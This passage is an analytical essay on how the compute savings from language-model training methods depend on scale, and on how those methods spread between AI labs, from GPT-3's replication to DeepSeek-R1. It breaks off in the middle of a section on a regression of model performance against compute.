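A published method can favour the developers with the most compute even if everyone adopts it on the same day, because the compute it saves may depend on the size of the training run. The compute-equivalent gain is then a function of training compute rather than a single number. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some result and the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP, the gain at that point is f(C).

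Take two invented methods. The first has a flat gain, so f(C) = 2 for every run. The second has a gain that grows slowly:

f(C) = (C / 1e16)^0.15.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Flat gain | Growing gain | Compute with the second method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 | 2 | 1 | 1e16 |
| 1e18 | 2 | 2.0 | 5.0e17 |
| 1e21 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.8e20 |
| 1e26 | 2 | 32 | 3.2e24 |

A researcher who compared the two methods at 1e17 FLOP would measure gains of 2 and 1.4, and might drop the second. But at 1e26 FLOP, the second method's gain is 16 times as large as the first's. Below 1e16 FLOP, the second method's gain, f(C), is less than 1, so it does worse than the method it replaces.

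If one developer has ten times the compute of another and both adopt the flat method, the effective ratio between them stays at 10. If both adopt the second method, the ratio grows to about 15 (10^(1/0.85)), measured by the compute that the old method would need to match their models. A hundredfold lead grows to about 225. The smaller developer still trains a better model than before, but it falls further behind the larger one.

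The gain from a new method grows with compute when the method makes error fall faster as compute increases. Part of a language model's error is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers often find that the rest is proportional to C^(−a). If the new method has a larger exponent b, then f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If the exponents are equal, f(C) is constant.

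### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

The main evidence that real improvements behave like this comes from an attempt to explain an earlier estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model's parameters count for more the later it appeared:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)).

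Here N is the number of parameters, Y the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year and g the rate of progress. A matching formula covers training data. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of about 22,000.

The equation makes progress depend only on the date. But developers were also using about four times as much compute each year, so a single old method whose gain grew with scale would have looked like a steady stream of new methods. Ho and colleagues also tried equations with changing exponents. These fitted almost as well as the one they chose, so they could not tell from their data which description was right.

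In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising (rescaling) the signals inside the network before each layer instead of after it. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW gave 1.67. Rotary encoding, a way of marking the order of tokens, gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

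These gains did not multiply. The full comparison was between a modern Transformer and an LSTM, the previous leading design, which reads text one token at a time. If the separate gains had multiplied, the Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Four of the later changes to the Transformer should together have given a 3.55-fold gain but gave only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing changes separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. A developer who reads about several new methods should likewise expect a combined gain smaller than the product of the published ones.

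Including rough estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts (2), better data (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6) brings the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

The answer, according to Gundlach and colleagues, is that the gain from the Transformer grows with scale. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted the reducible error of each:

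LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Given these exponents, this ratio almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

The gain from later changes to the Transformer depended much less on compute. Without four of these changes, the exponent was 0.089 instead of 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as constant across compute levels. This is only roughly right, because even this small difference would about double the gain between 1e16 FLOP and 1.3e22 FLOP, the figure they use for notable models in 2023. That is still small compared with the effect of replacing the LSTM.

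### How to divide a training budget

The second scale-dependent change corrected the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed C must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small models in the original experiments.

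To price the mistake, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula for error was correct:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69.

They put the parameter count N and number of training tokens D that Kaplan's rule gives for a budget into their formula for the loss L, then calculated how little compute a well-balanced run would need to reach the same loss. The two rules agree almost exactly near 1e19 FLOP. Above that, the correct rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.8 at 1e21 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3e22 and 18 at 1e24. These figures are partly hypothetical, because many developers never disclosed which rule they followed. Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation and found a factor of 2 to 4 for the frontier models of their time.

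A small developer loses nothing from this kind of scale dependence, because its models were close to the right balance under the old rule and switching to the new one is free. Only discovering the mistake was expensive. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that responds to Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that the correction came late because the error mattered little until runs became very large, and because exposing it took a series of large runs.

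At 1.3e22 FLOP, the extrapolated gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule is 352-fold. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by about 2.6, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, for a total of about 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of the gains because gains multiply. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed total (ln 1,309 ÷ ln 3,360). At 1e16 FLOP, the same decade of progress might give only a 20-fold gain, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

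### How much the extrapolation can support

The total depends heavily on a small difference between two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the error at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Varying it another way gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. An earlier version of their study put the total for 2023 at 6,930, about twice the current figure. The conclusion about shares changes much less. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of that earlier version, attributed less than 10 per cent of the improvement to the small, flat gains, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for a majority of the improvement in every variant of the later analysis.

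The experiments were also very small. The final ones took three days on eight V100s, a chip two generations older than the H100. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI review of the paper's first version, Ho objects that the paper extrapolates from LSTM runs below 1e17 FLOP to models trained with 1e23. Exponents could change over such a wide range. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and hardly any time learning how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

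Evidence from actual models of the period supports at least the early part of the curve. The fitted gain at 2017 compute levels is about a factor of 77. Ho and colleagues attributed a factor of 60 to the Transformer, and the original Transformer paper's translation results imply 20 to 50. No comparable check exists at 1e22 FLOP, because nobody trains LSTMs of that size.

### Which methods helped a small GPT-2

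The translation estimate comes from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which examines how far language models could improve if compute stopped growing. The paper divides improvements into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which need large models to be effective. It reviews published results and tests five methods on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters.

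Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the plain model took to reach its final error, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same error. If the modified model never reached that error, the gain is calculated at the lowest error it did reach.

| Method | What it does | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Rescales signals inside the network | 1.84 | 1.42 |
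| Rotary embeddings | Mark the order of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data to and from slow memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored data between attention heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention does not reduce the number of steps, but it shortened training of the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes.

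Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the first three methods are compute-independent and the last two compute-dependent, but their results only weakly support this. The combined gain from the first three halved when the model doubled in size, so these methods may also depend on scale, helping small developers more. The figures for the last two are doubtful, because in the larger model both ended with a lower error than the plain GPT-2, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The study also covers only two model sizes, trained for a twelfth of the usual number of steps, which is too little to establish a trend.

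Multi-query attention was also a poor test case because its purpose is to make a finished model cheaper to run, which the experiment did not measure, as a commenter points out under *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on the forum LessWrong. The commenter also argues that a gain can grow with scale and still be predictable from small runs. Mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, like the Transformer, first appeared in small experiments of roughly 1e19 FLOP. In the invented example above, a researcher who measured the second method at 1e17, 1e18 and 1e19 FLOP would see gains of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8 and could extrapolate to larger runs.

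In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by one of the co-authors, Josephson (2025) answers a similar objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. Josephson argues that leading labs now run "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, and that runs of this size reveal scale-dependent gains that most independent researchers could not see. This is plausible as an account of who discovers a method, but a small developer who learns of the result from someone else does not need those runs.

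### Measurements at larger sizes

The best test beyond tiny models comes from mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. They compared the compute these models needed with that of "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. The gain over dense models rose with compute in every design they tested.

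Tian and colleagues used runs of at most 3e20 FLOP to predict a gain of more than 7 at 1e22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3 per cent of its experts. They then trained such a model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta, with 0.85 billion active parameters, matched the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model with about a seventh of the compute. The growth of the gain could therefore be predicted from runs at least ten times smaller, as the critic of Sanderson and colleagues had argued.

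The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues uses a flat factor of 2, which now looks too low for current designs, although many of these appeared after the study period ended in 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues on these grounds that the reconstruction understates how much progress depends on scale. It also cites an older paper that estimated a 20-fold gain at only 1e20 FLOP, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

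Optimisers show no such clear pattern. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the best methods' advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. But *Muon* (2025), a paper on using the Muon optimiser with mixture-of-experts, reports that Muon needed 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's compute at every size, with a slight improvement in larger models. Batch size may matter more than model size. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW became unstable and gained little as they enlarged the batches, which helps explain why Muon is worth more to developers with large clusters.

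Better training data may favour small developers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained models with up to 1e19 FLOP. They judged the models by ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by error on a fixed text. Better data gave a gain of 12, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues could not have seen the gain from better data, because they trained all their models on the same data.

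The recipes may have looked weak because the runs were too small. Several of the changes are meant to keep very large runs stable, and Patel and Han note that the problems these changes solve never arise in small runs. The gain from data may shrink in larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, careful data selection is a scale-dependent improvement that helps developers with little compute the most.

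In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the upper limit on the scores that models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. On four benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2 per cent. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget gained little on most of these tests after 2022, but much more in mathematics, where training models to reason has had a large effect.

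### Methods used after pre-training

Gundlach et al. and Sanderson et al. did not measure reinforcement learning or other post-training methods, which have produced many of the largest recent gains. Gundlach et al. cite one estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models use more compute for every answer.

One reason to expect these methods to depend on scale is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so a model that almost never finds one has almost nothing to learn from. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones, but concedes that nobody has measured f(C) for these methods. A clean comparison is hard to design because data selection, pre-training and later training all affect the outcome. Epoch AI says reasoning training would probably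 have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, even though someone could have thought of it then.

Scale may matter less for post-training in one respect, because the relevant size is mainly that of the starting model, and a group can download a large model that someone else has trained.

### What a small developer gains from knowing every method

A developer that learned of every improvement immediately would not have to find out for itself which methods work at which scale, and it could skip methods that only help models larger than it can train. But it would still get only the gain that each method gives at the scale the developer can train.

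For mixture-of-experts, the resulting disadvantage is modest. The formula that Tian and colleagues fitted implies that the gain from a design like Ling-mini-beta rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continues up to the frontier, a company with a tenth of a frontier developer's compute gets about four fifths of that developer's gain, and a university group with a thousandth gets about half. Even half is valuable. At the speed assumed earlier for eight H100s, a run like Ling-mini-beta's would take about three weeks, while the equivalent dense model would take more than four months. The actual saving would be somewhat smaller, because the chips must also hold all 17.5 billion parameters of the full model, most of which are idle at any moment.

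The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM no longer separates developers in the same way, because all of them already use Transformers. Under the assumptions of Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but no more efficient relative to dense Transformers. Transformers still benefit more from extra compute than LSTMs did. By their exponents, ten times as much compute reduced an LSTM's reducible error by 14 per cent, and it reduces a Transformer's by 19 per cent. The switch to Transformers therefore made a lead in compute more valuable, even though it improved everyone's models.

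A developer whose compute never grew would miss most of the measured progress. Using the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, and a 155-fold gain for runs that stayed at 1e18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers. These estimates share the weaknesses of the extrapolation and leave out most of the gains from better data.

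The falling cost of reproducing an old model is more encouraging. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat, a public project by Karpathy, can now train a model for $73 that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By the essay's rough guess, this 600-fold fall combines cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better data (8), better learning methods (5) and more efficient code (2.5). That implies a hundredfold gain from software at a scale that one machine with eight H100s can handle in three hours.

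Chinese open-weight companies are far above that scale, training their models with more than 300 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated a total gain of 3,360. If these companies knew all the methods, they would miss only the extra gain between their scale and the frontier's. A university that trains from scratch with 1e21 FLOP would miss considerably more, and would gain the most from better data and from methods whose benefit doesn't change with scale.

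## How methods leave the labs that find them

Other developers can learn about a lab's method from a paper, from released code or weights, or from someone who worked on it. They may also see that a rival's model can do something new and work out how to do it. Companies can block some of these routes more easily than others, and leading companies now publish much less than they did when OpenAI announced GPT-3.

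### GPT-3, a method described in print

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It kept the weights private, but its paper described the architecture, the training process and the settings. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers caught up. Its case studies of nine models draw on interviews and emails with about 30 experts.

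Seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. An open equivalent, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months and came out in May 2022. Cottier counts it as equal to GPT-3 because its accuracy was only about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 benchmarks. It was only loosely open, since researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights. As late as November 2022, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that nobody could simply download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

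The seven-month figure refers to when DeepMind had Gopher, but outsiders could learn nothing from the model until DeepMind published its paper a year later. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner and OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
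|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (90% range $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, mostly because Meta used more efficient chips rather than because OpenAI had published its method. Meta's Nvidia A100s can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used. Meta also still had to experiment. By these estimates, it spent about 2.5 times as much on trials and other preliminary work as on the final run, while OpenAI spent about three times as much. The ranges are too wide for a precise comparison, but nothing in them suggests that a published method removes most of the cost of experiments.

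Cottier concludes that compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise. For an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text. Expertise could partly make up for a smaller budget. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven labs had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a team had room for more mistakes, and four people with two years of combined experience in training large models would have been enough. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but only reached a model with 20 billion parameters.

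Lack of knowledge was a minor obstacle because the method was almost entirely public. Cottier estimates that publishing a model's settings saves a replicator about 8% of the compute (90% range 1% to 20%). EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings instead of searching for its own, which probably saved it about a month.

For DeepMind and Google, the most valuable part of the paper was the evidence that language models become predictably more useful as they get larger. Both already had the engineers, data and chips to build a large model. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's publications, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

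These case studies cover one family of models, and many of the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten. Still, they separate not knowing a method from lacking the resources to use it, two explanations for delays that people debating open-source AI tend to merge. Open developers took two years longer than OpenAI to build a model like GPT-3 because they lacked chips and experienced engineers, even though they could read how OpenAI had built it.

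### What the leading labs no longer publish

Cottier correctly predicted, with 70 per cent confidence, that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, then the top three developers of language models, would publish less about these models than in the previous three years. Cottier reasoned that as models improved, the companies would have more reason to protect their lead and commercial secrets, and to worry about misuse and regulation.

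In all of Cottier's cases, the developer had published the model's architecture, training process and settings. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators, shows how much this has changed. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney all scored zero for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture. According to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies usually disclose how their models perform on tests of capability and risk, but are most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models. An engineer who reads the documents released with a closed model can therefore learn what the model does, but little about how to build one.

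The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. That drop overstates the decline in transparency, because the Stanford team raised its standards, replaced some indicators and added companies that scored poorly. There are clearer signs of a decline. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, the largest falls, although both built their reputations on open weights.

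The index also covers many things that matter little to someone copying a method, such as usage policies and data workers' pay. DeepSeek scored only 32, but its technical reports are among the most useful sources on how to train a large model. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company hides its methods.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The new rules made it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques and work that might expose weaknesses in the company's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. One of its researchers told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general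 use now" (quoted in Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

DeepMind's six-month delay before publication is longer than the recent average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier, so open developers may reach a capability before DeepMind publishes the method behind it. The paper can still help them by showing a more efficient way to achieve the same capability.

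Start-ups publish little too. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues studied 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026). More than half had never played a leading role in a paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of all citations in the data, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The study understates how much AI companies disclose because it left out blog posts and technical reports, where many of them now describe their work.

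The article also gives an economic explanation. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still profit from it because patents protect them, whereas AI companies usually gain little by disclosing a technique. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody paid to use it.

Secrecy now also affects outsiders who see a lab's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what external evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to an October 2026 report (Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

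### Released weights and code

Released weights pass on a model's architecture as well as its capability, because other developers can't run the model without knowing how many layers it has, how its attention works and how it divides its experts. The weights don't reveal the training data, the order of the training stages or the designs the company tried and rejected. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30 points on the index.

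Open training code saves engineering time, especially for small groups. Cottier estimates that the lack of open code for training very large models delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, probably because Meta had more engineers. A shortage of large public datasets, and of code for preparing them, delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks. The release of open-source training tools was the third most important factor in speeding up the development of models like GPT-3, after publicity about what GPT-3 could do and donated compute.

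These effects build on each other. A group that releases a dataset or a program for splitting a model across chips makes the next group's model easier to build, even if the original developer releases nothing more. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. A lab that wants to keep a model to itself would have to worry about the tools and datasets around it as well as the weights.

*How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) describes how companies take an open tool, improve it in private and let the public version go out of date. Its main example is reinforcement learning on large mixture-of-experts models, the design that most leading open-weight models use. No fully open recipe for this training existed in May 2026. A university group could read about the method and download a model trained with it, but would have to build much of the software itself.

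### Researchers who change jobs

A researcher who moves to another lab brings knowledge that seldom appears in papers, such as which ideas failed and which results the lab trusted enough to use in a large run. This knowledge can save the new employer months of experiments. Employers can forbid departing staff to take documents or code, but can hardly stop them from remembering which methods didn't work. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, started with people who had built GPT-3 and did not need to reconstruct the method from the paper.

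Most of the staff moves that researchers have measured are between companies that already have a great deal of compute. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left in 2023, but only two by the third quarter of 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer and co-leader of Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

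Higher pay draws researchers to the richest labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, pay at the two American labs is still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people leave the richest labs for other companies, for example OpenAI for the French company Mistral, and others leave to found their own. In 2024, two former DeepMind researchers started Reflection AI, which later announced plans for open-weight models.

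Nobody has measured how many methods these people take with them, or how quickly those methods spread. The pattern of moves suggests that knowledge spreads this way mainly among frontier developers, and that a fully open group benefits only once one of those developers publishes. Keeping papers secret may also encourage people to leave. Zeki's founder told Fortune that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its stricter publication rules, which may have made it less attractive to researchers who wanted to publish.

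### Once others know that it can be done

A company that sells access to a model can't hide what the model does. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, argues that in developing a technology, showing that a problem can be solved is usually harder than solving the engineering problem. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab succeeds, others know that the effort is worthwhile.

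AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence, is a good test because DeepMind showed its results months before explaining how it worked. At first, outsiders knew that it used attention to compare related protein sequences, that a single trained system produced the structure, and that one part of that system handled rotations in space consistently. They did not know the exact architecture, error function or training techniques.

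Within seven months of DeepMind outlining AlphaFold 2, a small academic team had used the outline to build RoseTTAFold. The team published its paper on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the full method. On one measure of accuracy from an international competition, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. The outline was enough for the team to get close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but some of the remaining gap probably came from details DeepMind had not yet disclosed.

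Academics could attempt RoseTTAFold because it took little compute to train. They used 64 V100s for four weeks, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 1.4e21 FLOP, about half of what AlphaFold 2 took. GPT-3 took more than 200 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold, and no university group alone replicated it in the two years after its release.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI disclosed even less about o1, the first reasoning model, which it announced in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering, and showed that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not reveal the model's size, its training data, the learning algorithm or how it scored the model's attempts. Partly to protect its competitive advantage, it showed users only summaries of the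 model's reasoning, which made it harder for rivals to train on the full text.

Other labs therefore knew the general approach and the result, but not the design. One possibility was that o1 searched through many candidate next steps, as a chess program does. Another was that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step of the reasoning. A third, much simpler possibility was that OpenAI had let the model write out whole solutions and rewarded the ones with correct final answers.

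DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement. Its report showed that the simple approach worked. DeepSeek trained its existing V3 model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The report also described failed attempts with tree search and with grading individual steps, which could save other developers from repeating them.

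The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), came from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

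The usual alternative to GRPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computing that the second network would need, and this saving matters most to developers with few chips.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4e24 FLOP in total and speculatively guesses 4e25 for o1. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning training within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement understates its lead.

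Developers took 23 months to release an open equivalent of GPT-3, whose method OpenAI had published, but only four to match a later OpenAI model with DeepSeek's R1, even though OpenAI had kept most of that model's method secret. The difference makes sense if compute is the main obstacle. Meta had to train a model the size of GPT-3 from scratch, whereas DeepSeek already had a strong model and could add reasoning for much less than that model had cost to train. A developer without a strong model would have been much slower. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's method might need about three months for a new training run.

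Fully open groups could then study the model and test and change a published method that had previously been secret, but they did not have DeepSeek's training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face started a project called Open R1 to rebuild the missing parts in public. In November 2025, ten months after R1, Ai2 released Olmo 3 and made the whole process available to others. Its reasoning models used a modified form of GRPO as well as distillation from stronger models.

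Competitors are less likely to rediscover a method if they cannot see its effects. AlphaFold 2 and o1 could do things that no earlier system could, so competitors knew there was something to find. But if a lab finds a way to train the same model with 20 per cent less compute, users see no difference, and competitors may never learn that the method exists. Secrecy should therefore protect efficiency improvements better than new capabilities, unless someone who knows the method moves to another lab.

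### Open methods help closed labs too

Methods that DeepSeek publishes are equally available to OpenAI and Ai2. A frontier developer might want to use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, because it reduces the memory a language model needs as it writes. With standard multi-head attention, the model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each attention head of each layer. In a long conversation, these vectors take up a large part of the chips' memory.

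MLA stores one short vector for each token and layer, and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c.

Here h is the layer's internal representation of the token, c is the short vector, k and v are the keys and values, and the W matrices are learned in training. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads with 128 numbers in each key and value, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 576, about 57 times fewer, including 64 that record the token's position. Many other models already share keys and values between heads, so switching to MLA would save them less.

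Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2, but the method may save more money for a company with many customers. If a published method cut the cost of serving customers by 10 per cent, Anthropic would save about $270 million a year at its 2025 level of spending, and MiniMax would save about $5 million.

Outsiders can't tell whether frontier developers use MLA or GRPO, because those developers no longer describe their architectures or training methods in detail. Epoch AI notes that the large labs still follow the academic literature and can copy open models easily. It therefore doubts that copying does much to close a tenfold gap in compute. Open developers publish methods that their richer competitors can use, and get less information in return.

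Lambert agrees that closed labs learn from open reports, but argues that they usually gain less than open developers do because they are some months ahead and have already tried many of the same ideas. Open developers are closer to each other in progress, so one developer's report is more likely to answer a question that another is about to use compute to investigate. Lambert considers this a major advantage for China, where the leading companies publish thorough reports and share knowledge with each other.

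The possible saving is large, since research takes about 80 per cent of the compute behind a leading model by Lambert's estimate, which has a considerable margin of error. If reports from other labs let a developer skip a fraction s of its research, the cost of its next model falls to

1 − 0.8s

of what it would have been. Skipping a quarter of the research makes the model 20 per cent cheaper, and skipping half makes it 40 per cent cheaper. Even a developer that could skip all of it would still pay a fifth of the original cost, which is equivalent to having five times the budget. That would not make up for a tenfold gap, even if frontier developers gained nothing from the same reports.

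Actual savings are probably much smaller, because each company still has to fit a method to its own chips, data and software. Lambert adds that these all keep changing, so Chinese companies are unlikely to agree on one shared base model to save money. Open models also lack an advantage of ordinary open-source software, whose users find bugs and send back corrections. Someone who downloads a model may build a useful product with it, but the original developer still pays for nearly all of the next training run.

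## How much efficiency is shared and how much stays with one developer

If every improvement spread immediately, models from different developers trained with the same compute in the same month should perform about equally well. A persistent difference would mean that some developers had something the others lacked. Epoch AI suggests that fast spillovers could keep labs with little compute competitive without the research costs that are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable.

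In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested open-weight models under uniform conditions. They added closed models from other collections and calculated compute as six FLOP per parameter per token. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers to each question, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses.

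### Separating compute, time and developer

Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation

Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

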